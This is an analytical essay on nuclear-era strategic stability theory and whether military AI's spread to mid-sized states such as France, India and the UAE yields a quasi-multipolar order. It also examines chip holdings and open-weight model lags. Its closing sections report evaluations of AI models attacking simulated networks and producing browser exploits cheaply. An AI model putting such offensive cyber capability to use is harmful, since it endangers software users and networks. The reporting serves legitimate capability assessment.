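# Strategic Stability When Many States Hold Military AI

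## What strategic stability means

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, as the United States and the Soviet Union were each acquiring the means to destroy the other, and diplomats from both countries later used it to judge arms treaties. Analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces use, or hope to use, to identify targets in surveillance data and to advise commanders in a crisis. Military AI is also spreading well beyond the United States and China, to states such as India, Turkey and South Korea. Whether stability can survive when so many states hold military AI depends on what stability requires, and those requirements come from the nuclear case.

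### Punishment, denial and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack, and a state can do this in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would make the opponent lose more than it could gain by attacking. Deterrence by denial makes the attack itself unlikely to succeed or too demanding to carry out, for instance by using air defenses or by burying and hiding the targets.

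Denial is a poor way to protect cities against nuclear weapons. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling, who helped shape the theory, wrote that an air defense with an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb is a discouraging prospect (Schelling 1980). Denial can still support the threat of punishment by protecting bombers and missiles, because a defense that guarantees the survival of a large share of them leaves enough to retaliate.

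A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities, threatens this capability. The value of a force therefore depends on how much of it would survive an attack. Schelling reckoned that two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as two thousand that have a 10% chance of surviving one. He classed a weapon that can only kill civilians, and cannot hit the other side's missiles, as defensive because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. An accurate missile aimed at a silo is more worrying because it does give its owner such a reason. Schelling even suggested that the United States search hard for a way to detect submarines while hoping that none existed, because if both sides had undetectable missile submarines,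 neither would gain much from a surprise attack.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability is high when states in a crisis feel little pressure to strike first, and arms-race stability is high when states in peacetime feel little pressure to respond to a rival's build-up with their own. Either can exist without the other.

Schelling's gunfighters of the Old West have arms race stability but lack crisis stability. Each man owns a gun that can kill the other, and a second gun would add nothing, so there is no race to buy more as long as nobody is selling armor or a faster holster. But whoever draws first lives, so any quarrel between them can quickly turn into a gunfight.

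In the opposite case, two states keep adding missiles. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and a state thinks it needs 100 survivors to deter, a rival must fire just over 200 missiles to push an arsenal of 200 below that line. It must fire more than 800 against an arsenal of 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Two states that keep answering each other's purchases have no arms-race stability, but a first strike gets harder for both as their arsenals grow. Schelling warned that this picture was too simple to count as an argument for arms races. It also assumes that each missile carries one warhead. A missile that carries ten can threaten several silos at once, which returns the advantage to whoever fires first.

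Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, objected to separating the two parts, because both come from the same fear, acted on over different timescales. A state that fears for its forces can launch them within minutes or raise their alert level within hours. In August 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the US Air Force dispersed bombers from five bases. Over months, a state can move weapons to new locations. Acton thinks Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Over years, a state can build new weapons. Acton therefore calls a deterrence relationship stable if neither party has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a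 crisis.

This is persuasive as history, but as a definition it leaves out build-ups with other motives, which can be hard to tell apart from those driven by fear. *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025) collects three rival explanations for the growth of China's nuclear arsenal: that Beijing is restoring a deterrent which American advances had put at risk, that Xi Jinping sees warheads as a symbol of national power, and that China wants the means to coerce. Only the first fits Acton's definition neatly. But an American planner deciding whether to respond to the new missiles is under pressure in all three cases, which is a reason to keep arms-race stability as a separate, wider test.

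### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether two states that both prefer peace could end up at war even if both act rationally. In his book, he described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content if the burglar left, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

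A small game shows the mechanism. Two states each choose to wait or strike, and illustrative numbers represent how much a state values each outcome.

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **The state waits** | 10 | -10 |
| **The state strikes** | 6 | -4 |

Peace is the best outcome for both states, worth 10 to each, compared with 6 for a successful surprise attack. Let p be one state's estimate of the chance that the other will strike. Waiting is then worth 10(1 - p) - 10p, or 10 - 20p, and striking is worth 6(1 - p) - 4p, or 6 - 10p. Waiting is the better choice only while p is below 40%. Above that, even a state that wants peace does better by striking.

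If the gain from striking a waiting opponent then rises from 6 to 9 and nothing else changes, striking is worth 9 - 13p and the threshold drops to one in seven, about 14%. The gain might rise because one side's sensors now find more of the other's missiles. Neither side has become more aggressive, and both still like peace best, but a suspicion that was previously too weak to cause war is now enough.

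Schelling gave a general rule that covers both cases. A state waits as long as the odds of an attack, p/(1 - p), stay below the loss from striking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. Those losses are 4 and 6 in the first version, and 1 and 6 in the second. The rule also shows why a second-strike capability matters. If a state can hit back as hard after an attack as before it, waiting by mistake leaves it no worse off than a mutual strike, so the -10 in the table rises to -4. The loss from waiting by mistake is then zero, and waiting is the better choice whenever an attack is less than certain. The gunfighters would be in this position if each knew he would live long enough to shoot back with steady aim.

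Using payoffs that put the threshold at 50%, Schelling found that fear does not build on itself between two players who calculate, which was not the result he had set out to find. Suppose each knows there is a 20% chance that the other will attack through madness or accident. With the first set of payoffs above, 20% is below the threshold, so both wait. Each knows the other will wait, so neither has reason to fear more than the original 20% chance. With the second set, 20% is above the threshold, and both strike at once. In both cases, further reasoning about what the other player thinks doesn't change the outcome.

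The spiral returns when people act out of nervousness or rely on warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A worried side will set its system to react to less evidence, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. Its rival notices and does the same. For illustration, if each side's chance of launching by mistake is 5% plus half of the other's chance, both settle at 10%. If it is 5% plus nine-tenths of the other's, both settle at 50%, which is above the 40% threshold, so deliberate attack also becomes the rational choice. Both sides would be safer if their systems required more evidence before reacting. Schelling showed that two equally trustworthy states, if they had to have identical systems, could do best with no warning system at all.

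Critics have long objected that wars do not start this way. Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse argued in 1988 that misunderstanding the other side's plans is not the main motive for attack, and David Yost later made a similar case. Acton accepts the point but does not think it undermines the concept, because nobody claimed that nervous forces cause wars by themselves, only that they can turn a severe political crisis into a war. That seems right, and it means the game can measure how easily a crisis leads to war but not how often crises occur.

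### From a game to a treaty standard

Schelling and Morton Halperin turned the analysis into a policy program in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They thought that "a main determinant of the likelihood of war" was the state of military technology and military expectations (quoted in Gavin 2026, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*). If so, two enemies can make war less likely by agreeing on which weapons to build and how to deploy them, even if they settle none of their disputes.

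Gavin doubts that the United States, or Schelling himself, ever wanted strategic stability wholeheartedly. In July 1961 Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on Berlin that treated nuclear weapons as bargaining tools, to be fired, if at all, to send a message. The reason was extended deterrence, the promise to use one's own forces to protect an ally. A state that accepts that it cannot start a nuclear war without destroying itself will struggle to convince anyone that it would start one for West Berlin. So Washington wanted both stability and the leverage that comes from the risk of a crisis escalating out of control. These aims conflict, and any state with allies to protect or borders it wants to change may hold both.

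Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official and arms negotiator, took strategic stability to mean keeping down both the chance of nuclear war and the chance that either side would use nuclear arms for "decisive pressure in key areas of the world". He defined crisis stability more narrowly, as a situation in which neither side could gain from a first strike. He feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles and leave the president to choose between surrender and the destruction of cities on both sides. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, makes clear that his argument did not depend on the attack happening, because its plausibility alone would embolden Moscow. The same chapter charges him with conflating strategic stability with *American* strategic stability. The charge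 is hard to dispute, since he saw the world as steadier whenever the United States was ahead.

In June 1990, the two governments agreed on a version closer to Schelling's. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990) committed them to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, and balance offensive and defensive arms appropriately. They would put fewer warheads on each missile and give priority to systems that could survive an attack. Every January, they would tell each other what changes in numbers they planned for that year, and on-site inspectors would help check compliance.

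The idea of strategic stability was thirty years old by 1990, although *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability* (Arbatov, 2023) dates it to these negotiations. The paper also calls the 1990 text the first and last joint definition the two countries have had, but the text sets out aims for future talks more than it defines a term. For the first time, two enemies accepted the same test for their own weapons, though neither kept to it for long. Arbatov points out that America's missile defense program conflicts with the agreed balance of offense and defense, while Russia's heavy Sarmat missile conflicts with the agreement to spread out warheads and favor survivable systems.

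### What Washington, Moscow and Beijing mean by it

American officials mostly use "strategic stability" in its narrow, nuclear sense, though they seldom define it. Acton counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the Pentagon's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, but found no definition. Most of these uses accompanied policies meant to weaken the incentive to strike first, such as cutting land-based missiles to one warhead each. American scholars use the term in a similar way. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write that strategic stability exists when rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use.

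Russian usage is harder to define, and Acton compares it to spackling paste. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov has tied further nuclear cuts to missile defense and long-range conventional weapons, which belong to the narrow sense because both could threaten Russia's second strike. He has also tied cuts to the general balance of conventional forces, which falls outside that sense. Cai writes in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* that Russian experts distinguish two senses. In the narrow one, strategic forces are roughly equal and neither side tries to change that. In the broad one, two countries or alliances take political, economic and military measures that together make an offensive by either impossible.

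Russian thinking about deterrence is similarly broad. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) cites the Defense Ministry's military encyclopedia, where "strategic deterrence" covers both forcible and non-forcible measures to keep an opponent from any military action that could do strategic damage. Russian and American officials may therefore mean quite different activities when they speak of preserving deterrence.

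Much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed treats balance and symmetry as essential to strategic stability, and so doubts that the classic version can describe China's relations with a much stronger United States. Officially, China has sought to broaden the concept. Cai, a scholar at Fudan University, reports that in June 2016 China and Russia jointly declared that treating strategic stability as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons was out of date. Cai uses the term "complex strategic stability" for a version that covers the whole relationship between states and includes many more players than the two superpowers, among them weaker ones that use AI to offset their weakness.

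Non-nuclear weapons can now threaten nuclear forces, which gives some support to the broad reading. Acton accounts for this without stretching the concept to cover trade and diplomacy, by keeping the narrow test and adding any conventional weapon that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its ability to use them. This is the better solution because, if stability means good relations in general, anything a rival does can count as destabilizing, and the term is no longer useful for choosing between two weapons.

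### What the classic idea takes for granted

Even with that repair, the classic idea leans on four assumptions, each of which gets its own test further on.

The concept of strategic stability assumes two sides, but *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* (Greitens, 2026) counts nine nuclear powers today. Schelling had already noticed that two states will be slower to relax their alert systems toward each other if an attack might also come from elsewhere.

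Deterrence by retaliation assumes that the victim knows who attacked. If a state cannot tell whose weapon or code did the damage, its second-strike forces may deter nobody, even if they are intact.

Strategic stability assumes there is time to decide. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the alarm for war sounded by mistake. An officer was able to recognize the error before the nuclear-armed interceptors took off only because there was still time between the alarm and the launch. Trinkunas and Lin retell the story from Scott Sagan's history of such accidents.

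The concept of strategic stability also assumes that outsiders can count the weapons. Missiles and submarines suit the kind of inspection that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1990. Decades earlier, Schelling had identified warning systems as the exception. Inspectors cannot see how much evidence a state will demand before it retaliates, because that is a rule for a future decision. They also cannot see the thresholds of an AI system that helps to read warning data, because those are set in software that a rival cannot photograph or count.

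## What a quasi-multipolar order is

A pole is a state strong enough that the others must plan around it, and polarity is the number of such states. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Most scholars call the Cold War bipolar and the years after the Soviet collapse unipolar. They agree much less about the present, partly because they have never settled how strong a pole has to be. Lind (2024) collects several answers. John Mearsheimer requires a great power to have enough military strength to put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the most powerful state. Nuno Monteiro requires it to be able to sustain operations, without help, in at least one region beyond its own, at a level similar to the leading state.

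The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) meet neither standard. Yet *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI* (Cai and Zhang, 2025) discusses both, and concludes that the spread of military AI is helping to create a "technology-driven, quasi-multipolar security order". The phrase appears only in the abstract, without a definition, and the paper later says that new multipolar equilibria "remain unformed". The reading that best fits the paper's cases is that two states lead overall, while several others have enough capability or leverage to act independently in some areas. On this reading, a state can be very important in drones or chipmaking without matching either leading state overall.

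### The argument in four steps

Cai and Zhang start from the technology and work up to the international system:

1. Military AI is general-purpose, ambiguous between civil and military use, cheap to copy and dependent on local data.
2. These traits lower the barriers to acquiring it.
3. States outside the great powers therefore gain autonomy.
4. The choices those states make reshape strategic stability.

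"General-purpose" here means that skill in one military use carries over to others. In a nuclear program, producing fissile material, designing the warhead and delivering it are separate problems, while AI software can be reused more easily across tasks. Programmers first used the toolkits PyTorch and TensorFlow for civilian tasks such as image recognition, but the same toolkits can support drone targeting or radar processing. The Emirati arms group EDGE applied algorithms acquired with Turkish and Chinese drones to ground robots, patrol boats and air defenses.

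Export controls are hard to enforce because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. A model that detects objects for a self-driving car needs little retraining to find targets for a drone, and an inspector cannot tell from the code which use a buyer intends. Copying a trained model also costs almost nothing, so an army can load one onto thousands of drones. Nobody can recall an algorithm after it leaks, so Cai and Zhang expect a technological lead to give its owner only a temporary advantage.

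Cai and Zhang think local data puts smaller states that buy military AI on a more equal footing with the great powers that sell it, because the great powers need such data to improve their own systems. Singapore recorded drone flights in its dense streets because American data from open terrain was a poor guide to flying there. The UAE gained experience of jamming and camouflage in Yemen and Libya.

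These traits fit together less well than the argument requires. Cai and Zhang write that Singapore's urban data has limited value to other countries, so it is unclear what a great power would give for it. Software is easy to copy once it is finished, but training a large model takes advanced chips, which depend on Dutch machines and Korean memory. If AI no longer had physical bottlenecks, the Netherlands and South Korea would have no leverage, and the paper would lose two of its best examples. The barriers have probably fallen a long way for a target-recognition model that runs on a drone, but they remain high for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time.

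### Five patterns

Cai and Zhang sort ten states by technological capability and by how closely they align with a great power.

| Pattern | Capability | Position | Examples | Where the advantage comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | Medium | Closely aligned | Japan, Australia | Joint development and shared data |
| Transfer | Low | Flexible | Pakistan, UAE | Imported systems, adapted at home |
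| Hedging | Medium | Flexible | Singapore, India | Purchases from rival suppliers |
| Chokepoint | Medium | Flexible | Netherlands, South Korea | Control of one step in the chip supply chain |
| Autonomous | High | Independent | France, Germany | Domestic and European development |

Even close US allies can face limits on their access to American military technology. Japan first picked Lockheed Martin to help with its next fighter, but the company was reluctant to share key stealth technology, and in December 2022 Japan chose to develop the aircraft with Britain and Italy instead. Australia has had more success with Boeing Australia, which worked with the Royal Australian Air Force to develop the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones. The US military has acquired at least one for its own research.

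Pakistan bought five Chinese CH-4 combat drones in January 2021 and ten more in May 2024. It has also agreed to build another Chinese model at home and turned to Turkey as a second supplier. The UAE started as a buyer and now sells drones and surveillance systems to other states in the Middle East and Africa. Singapore has committed to 20 American F-35 fighters, is working with France on aerial refueling, and is exploring counter-drone systems with Israel. India buys from the United States, Russia and Israel, which makes its equipment hard to connect.

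The chokepoint states depend on a few companies. The Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. According to Cai and Zhang, Samsung and SK Hynix control over 90% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work fast. France and Germany aim for independence in every area. France announced a military AI agency in March 2024 to avoid relying on other powers. Germany's Uranos project combines data from radars, drones and satellites to warn of Russian threats, and leaves the final decision to human commanders.

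The result is a qualitative typology that measures neither capability nor stability. Cai and Zhang give no rule for telling a "medium" state from a "high" one. Some placements are odd. The table groups the Netherlands and South Korea, both treaty allies of the United States, with India but classes Japan as closely aligned. It omits Israel and also Turkey, whose drones supply the opening example, Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenian forces in 2020. Crews on the ground flew those TB2 drones by remote control, so the war is better evidence about cheap drones than about AI.

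### Why the effects do not add up to a verdict

Cai and Zhang give three reasons to expect more stability. Washington cannot cut China off from advanced chips without persuading the Dutch and the South Koreans, who have interests of their own. A state with several arms suppliers is harder to coerce, because no single supplier can leave it without weapons. Regional powers with drones and other means of denial can also inflict greater losses on states that intervene against them.

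On the other side, AI can shrink the time between spotting a target and firing at it to minutes or seconds, and a mid-sized state's less mature warning system may be more likely to misread signals. The technology also spreads to groups that no government controls. Yemen's Houthi forces already use drones, and a state attacked by such a group may blame and strike the government behind it. Software that anyone can download also weakens arms control, which has relied on equipment that inspectors can find. Cai and Zhang write that the net effect depends on whether institutions and governance can keep up with the spread.

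The stabilizing and destabilizing effects are also hard to weigh against each other because only some of them bear on strategic stability in the narrow sense. Shorter decision times do, because they add to the pressure to strike first. A Dutch export license doesn't affect that pressure. It may affect arms racing, though the direction is unclear, since a China that can still buy chipmaking machines has less to fear but can also build more. Having several suppliers protects a state from pressure, but this has little clear bearing on whether anyone will strike first. Only regional denial discourages attack itself, and Cai and Zhang are referring to intervention against weaker states, which is quite different from a first strike on a nuclear rival. Most of the stabilizing effects fall under Cai's broader notion of stability, and gains of that kind cannot simply offset a more dangerous crisis.

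### Three hard cases

The Netherlands is not a pole, and even in chipmaking, its specialty, it has been only partly independent of Washington. Both Washington and Beijing have to plan around one Dutch firm, ASML. After American pressure began in 2019, the Dutch government imposed a de facto ban on sending EUV machines to China, but it kept licenses for an older generation of equipment until 2023–2024. Cai and Zhang see this as a calculated use of leverage. The record also fits a small ally that gave way on the most important item and bought time on the rest. On either reading, the Dutch can put pressure on customers by withholding machines, but this power does not protect their borders, and it would shrink if a rival learned to build the machines.

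The autonomy of a state that rents computing power depends on whether it rents only to train its models or also to run them. Cai and Zhang point out that a small country can train military models on servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all American companies, and that these companies struggle to tell a medical image task from military reconnaissance. If the state downloads the trained model and runs it on its own hardware, it has some autonomy. After a cutoff it could still use that model, but it couldn't train the next version on the rented servers, and the model would become outdated. A state that runs its model on rented servers during a war has very little autonomy, because it would lose the weapon in a cutoff. Its access also depends on the provider not noticing, or not minding, what the servers are for.

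Australia is the hardest case to judge. It wants to take part in Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's program for linking sensors and forces into one network. To join, it must rebuild how it collects, stores and processes military data to meet American standards. Cai and Zhang ask how much control Australia would keep over its own data, and say that nobody has a satisfactory answer. One practical test is whether Australia could withdraw its data during a crisis and still fight with what was left. If it could not, its AI would strengthen the American pole without adding another center of decision. Australia would still be a mid-sized holder, a state outside the leading two that can field, adapt or withhold important AI technology, but an order is quasi-multipolar only if such states are free to use the capabilities they hold.

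By that standard, India and France come closest among the ten. But France's history also shows a problem with the term, because its definition fits the Cold War of the later 1960s, which nearly everyone calls bipolar. France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, each against the wishes of the superpower it had relied on. There were then two leading states and several others that could act independently in an area of great importance. A quasi-multipolar order is therefore better understood as a kind of bipolarity than as an alternative to it. Today's version would differ in how many states can act this way, in how many areas, and in how much they must give up to do so.

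### How many poles there are now

The two main alternatives to the multipolar view differ on China, but both hold that no third state is comparable to it. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that people who see many poles confuse power with influence. They say Washington's failure to pacify Afghanistan shows the limits of its influence, whereas polarity concerns resources, above all military and economic ones. A multipolar system needs at least three roughly matched states at the top, and they don't think there are even two. China has less than 20% of the American level in eight of the 13 kinds of system that let the United States dominate the air, the open sea and space. They call the result "partial unipolarity", meaning that the American lead has narrowed but remains large.

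Some of their evidence does not fit the ranking neatly. They measure technology by payments for intellectual property, of which the United States receives $125 billion a year, Germany $59 billion, Japan $47 billion and China almost $12 billion. Japanese firms earn 7% of the world's high-tech profits and Chinese firms 6%. These figures support their case that America is far ahead. But they also put Japan above China on both measures and Germany above it on the first, which weakens the claim that no candidate for third place comes near China on any metric. Technological strength seems to be spread differently from military strength, which is roughly what the word "quasi-multipolar" is meant to describe.

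Lind tried to set a measurable threshold for great-power status instead of relying on impressions. She took a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which historians and political scientists largely agree, and calculated each one's strength as a share of the leading state's. She calls the middle half of these values the normal range.

| Share of the leading state's level | Normal range | Median | China |
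|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | 130% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28% | 15% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 32% |
| Military personnel | 88–267% | 175% | 153% |

The second row multiplies total output by output per person to correct for countries that are large but poor. Adjusted for purchasing power, China's economy is 1.3 times the size of America's, but its output per person is only about 28% of the American figure. The product is about 36% of America's, still more than twice the Soviet Union's 16% in 1970. China is the only challenger above the bottom of every range. Germany's military spending was 7% of America's and Japan's was 5%, so Germany would have to more than triple its share to reach the threshold. India and Russia are near the economic thresholds but far below the one for military spending.

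The method has a weakness that matters for mid-sized states. If the threshold is the 25th percentile of readings from recognized great powers, a quarter of those readings fall below it by definition. Lind's list also names six great powers for 1950–1990, including France and Britain, a period she calls bipolar. She needs a further test to narrow the six to two, taken from Hans Morgenthau and Øystein Tunsjø, which reserves the term superpower for states far ahead of the next in rank. With that test, her case for two poles is strong, but it gives less reason to think that the states below them are unimportant.

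The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* objected that Brooks and Wohlforth were increasingly out of step with what leaders around the world say. That doesn't refute a claim about resources, although leaders who believe in many poles may well plan around more states. Emma Ashford restated the multipolar case in her book *First Among Equals* in August 2025, and Quillette's *The Multipolarity Mirage* (2025) replied with a defense of America's efforts to preserve the existing order. That December, Lind (2025) addressed the best evidence for multipolarity in *The Multipolar Mirage*. Between 1990 and 2022, middle powers doubled their share of world output, from about 15% to 30%, and of military spending, from about 7% to 15%. Lind accepts that they have grown more influential but finds that none of them crosses her threshold. In a 2026 book, Randall Schweller also counts two poles and calls the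 system "unbalanced bipolarity".

Cai and Zhang's claim is wrong if it means that a third state now ranks with the United States and China. It holds up as a claim about particular areas, where the disagreement is over the cost of imitating advanced weapons. Lind's thresholds rest on the assumption that a state with a large economy buys whatever weapons its era requires. Brooks and Wohlforth add that modern weapons are much harder to imitate than the battleships with which Germany challenged Britain before 1914. Cai and Zhang think AI makes imitation cheap again. If they are right, a state could become dangerous well before this showed in its GDP or defense budget.

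## How widely military AI capability has spread

Cai and Zhang's argument depends on military AI being cheap to imitate, but the cost depends on what a state is trying to copy. Military AI includes the chips that train and run models, the models themselves, the weapons that carry software, recordings from the battlefield, and organizations that know how to use all of these. Very few states could supply their own chips, while dozens own armed drones, so no single figure can describe how widely military AI has spread.

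### Chips and computing power

Computing power is the easiest layer to measure because a handful of companies design nearly all the chips. The research organization Epoch AI has measured it in three ways.

| What Epoch AI counted | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of AI clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
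| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies only) | just over 5% | under 25%, including other US firms |

The newest of these estimates, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, dates from October 2026 and relies on customs records. The May 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's survey of large clusters, in which Germany, Japan and France play only marginal roles. The ownership figures, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leave out chips smuggled into China. That omission matters, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.)

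Two independent estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's AI computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows the true figure, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the published ones as lower bounds. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, so even if China had twice the estimated amount, it would only be roughly level with Google.

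The gap also seems to be growing. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which summarizes Epoch AI's data, the United States took 60–63% of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, can't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

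How widely military AI capability has spread among mid-sized states depends on whether one counts those that host the chips, own them or make them. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* cites an Oxford University study that found 33 countries host data centers able to train or run AI, and 24 have the kind needed to train advanced models. But a data center in the Gulf may belong to an American firm. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recounts how Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, and reports that 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers. India's national AI program has deployed over 38,000 chips of its own, all foreign-made. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would come to less than 1% of Google's holdings.

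### A French model against the leaders

AI training is concentrated where the chips are. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. The best test of what a mid-sized holder can do is therefore Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 at its high setting on version 5.0.1, according to the firm's *Mistral* page. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at its maximum setting in a separate comparison by the firm. That comparison omits the index version, but a smaller Mistral model scores 4 in both sources, so the two scores are probably comparable.

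According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. None of its tests involves a military task, so a score of 26 does not mean that the French model is half as capable for military purposes. Raschka's breakdown shows that Mistral Large 4 does far better on knowledge work (40.6) than on science (13.0), so a weapons laboratory would notice the gap, but a staff officer who wants reports summarized may hardly notice it.

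The comparison is worse for France when price and speed are included. At its lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra still scores 43, and each task costs $1.42 and takes 3.7 minutes, compared with $2.06 and 20 minutes for Mistral Large 4. But Mistral publishes the model's weights, so French forces can run it on their own machines without US permission. Large 4 also improves on Mistral's previous model, Medium 3.5, which scored only 5.

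Chatham House thinks this kind of effort could make the AI industry multipolar. It divides the competition into races to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it, and expects smaller states to do better in the last two. It points to growing civilian-military AI sectors in the EU, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. But it accepts that the United States and China are firmly ahead at the frontier, calls its projections speculative, and does not examine whether the products work in battle.

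### The open-weight lag

Most states will not train a model like Mistral's, but they can download an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, though their uncertainty ranges overlap.

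The same data are good evidence for Cai and Zhang's view that followers need fewer resources. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about one-eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-5. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but it would have to be far too high for the difference to disappear.

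Open models may be more than four months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies host the open models for private testing, and a badly configured host lowers the score.

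Cyber operations are the best-measured military use of AI. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tested models in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that test as a model almost seven months older.

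AISI warns that these results cover only cyber capabilities and should not be extended to other fields. The four-month lag in hacking therefore cannot be used to estimate the lag in target recognition or campaign planning. The simulated network also had no active defenders. AISI does not claim that open models will reproduce the jump it saw in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains since its testing began.

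Later results give some reason for that caution. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. Since the two organizations use different tests, this doesn't show that the gap has widened. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws from the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

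All the open models in these cyber tests are Chinese. A third state can keep the models it has downloaded, but its next upgrade depends on a Chinese company deciding to publish again. If Beijing told its developers to stop publishing, other states would immediately start to fall further behind.

### Why a short lag does not mean equal power

Even if a model is easy to copy, each running copy needs chips. If two states have the same model and one has fifty times as many chips of the same kind, it can run about fifty times as many copies. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for.

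Any state can afford to run a single cyberattack with AI, and so can many criminals. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latter two both Chinese open models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

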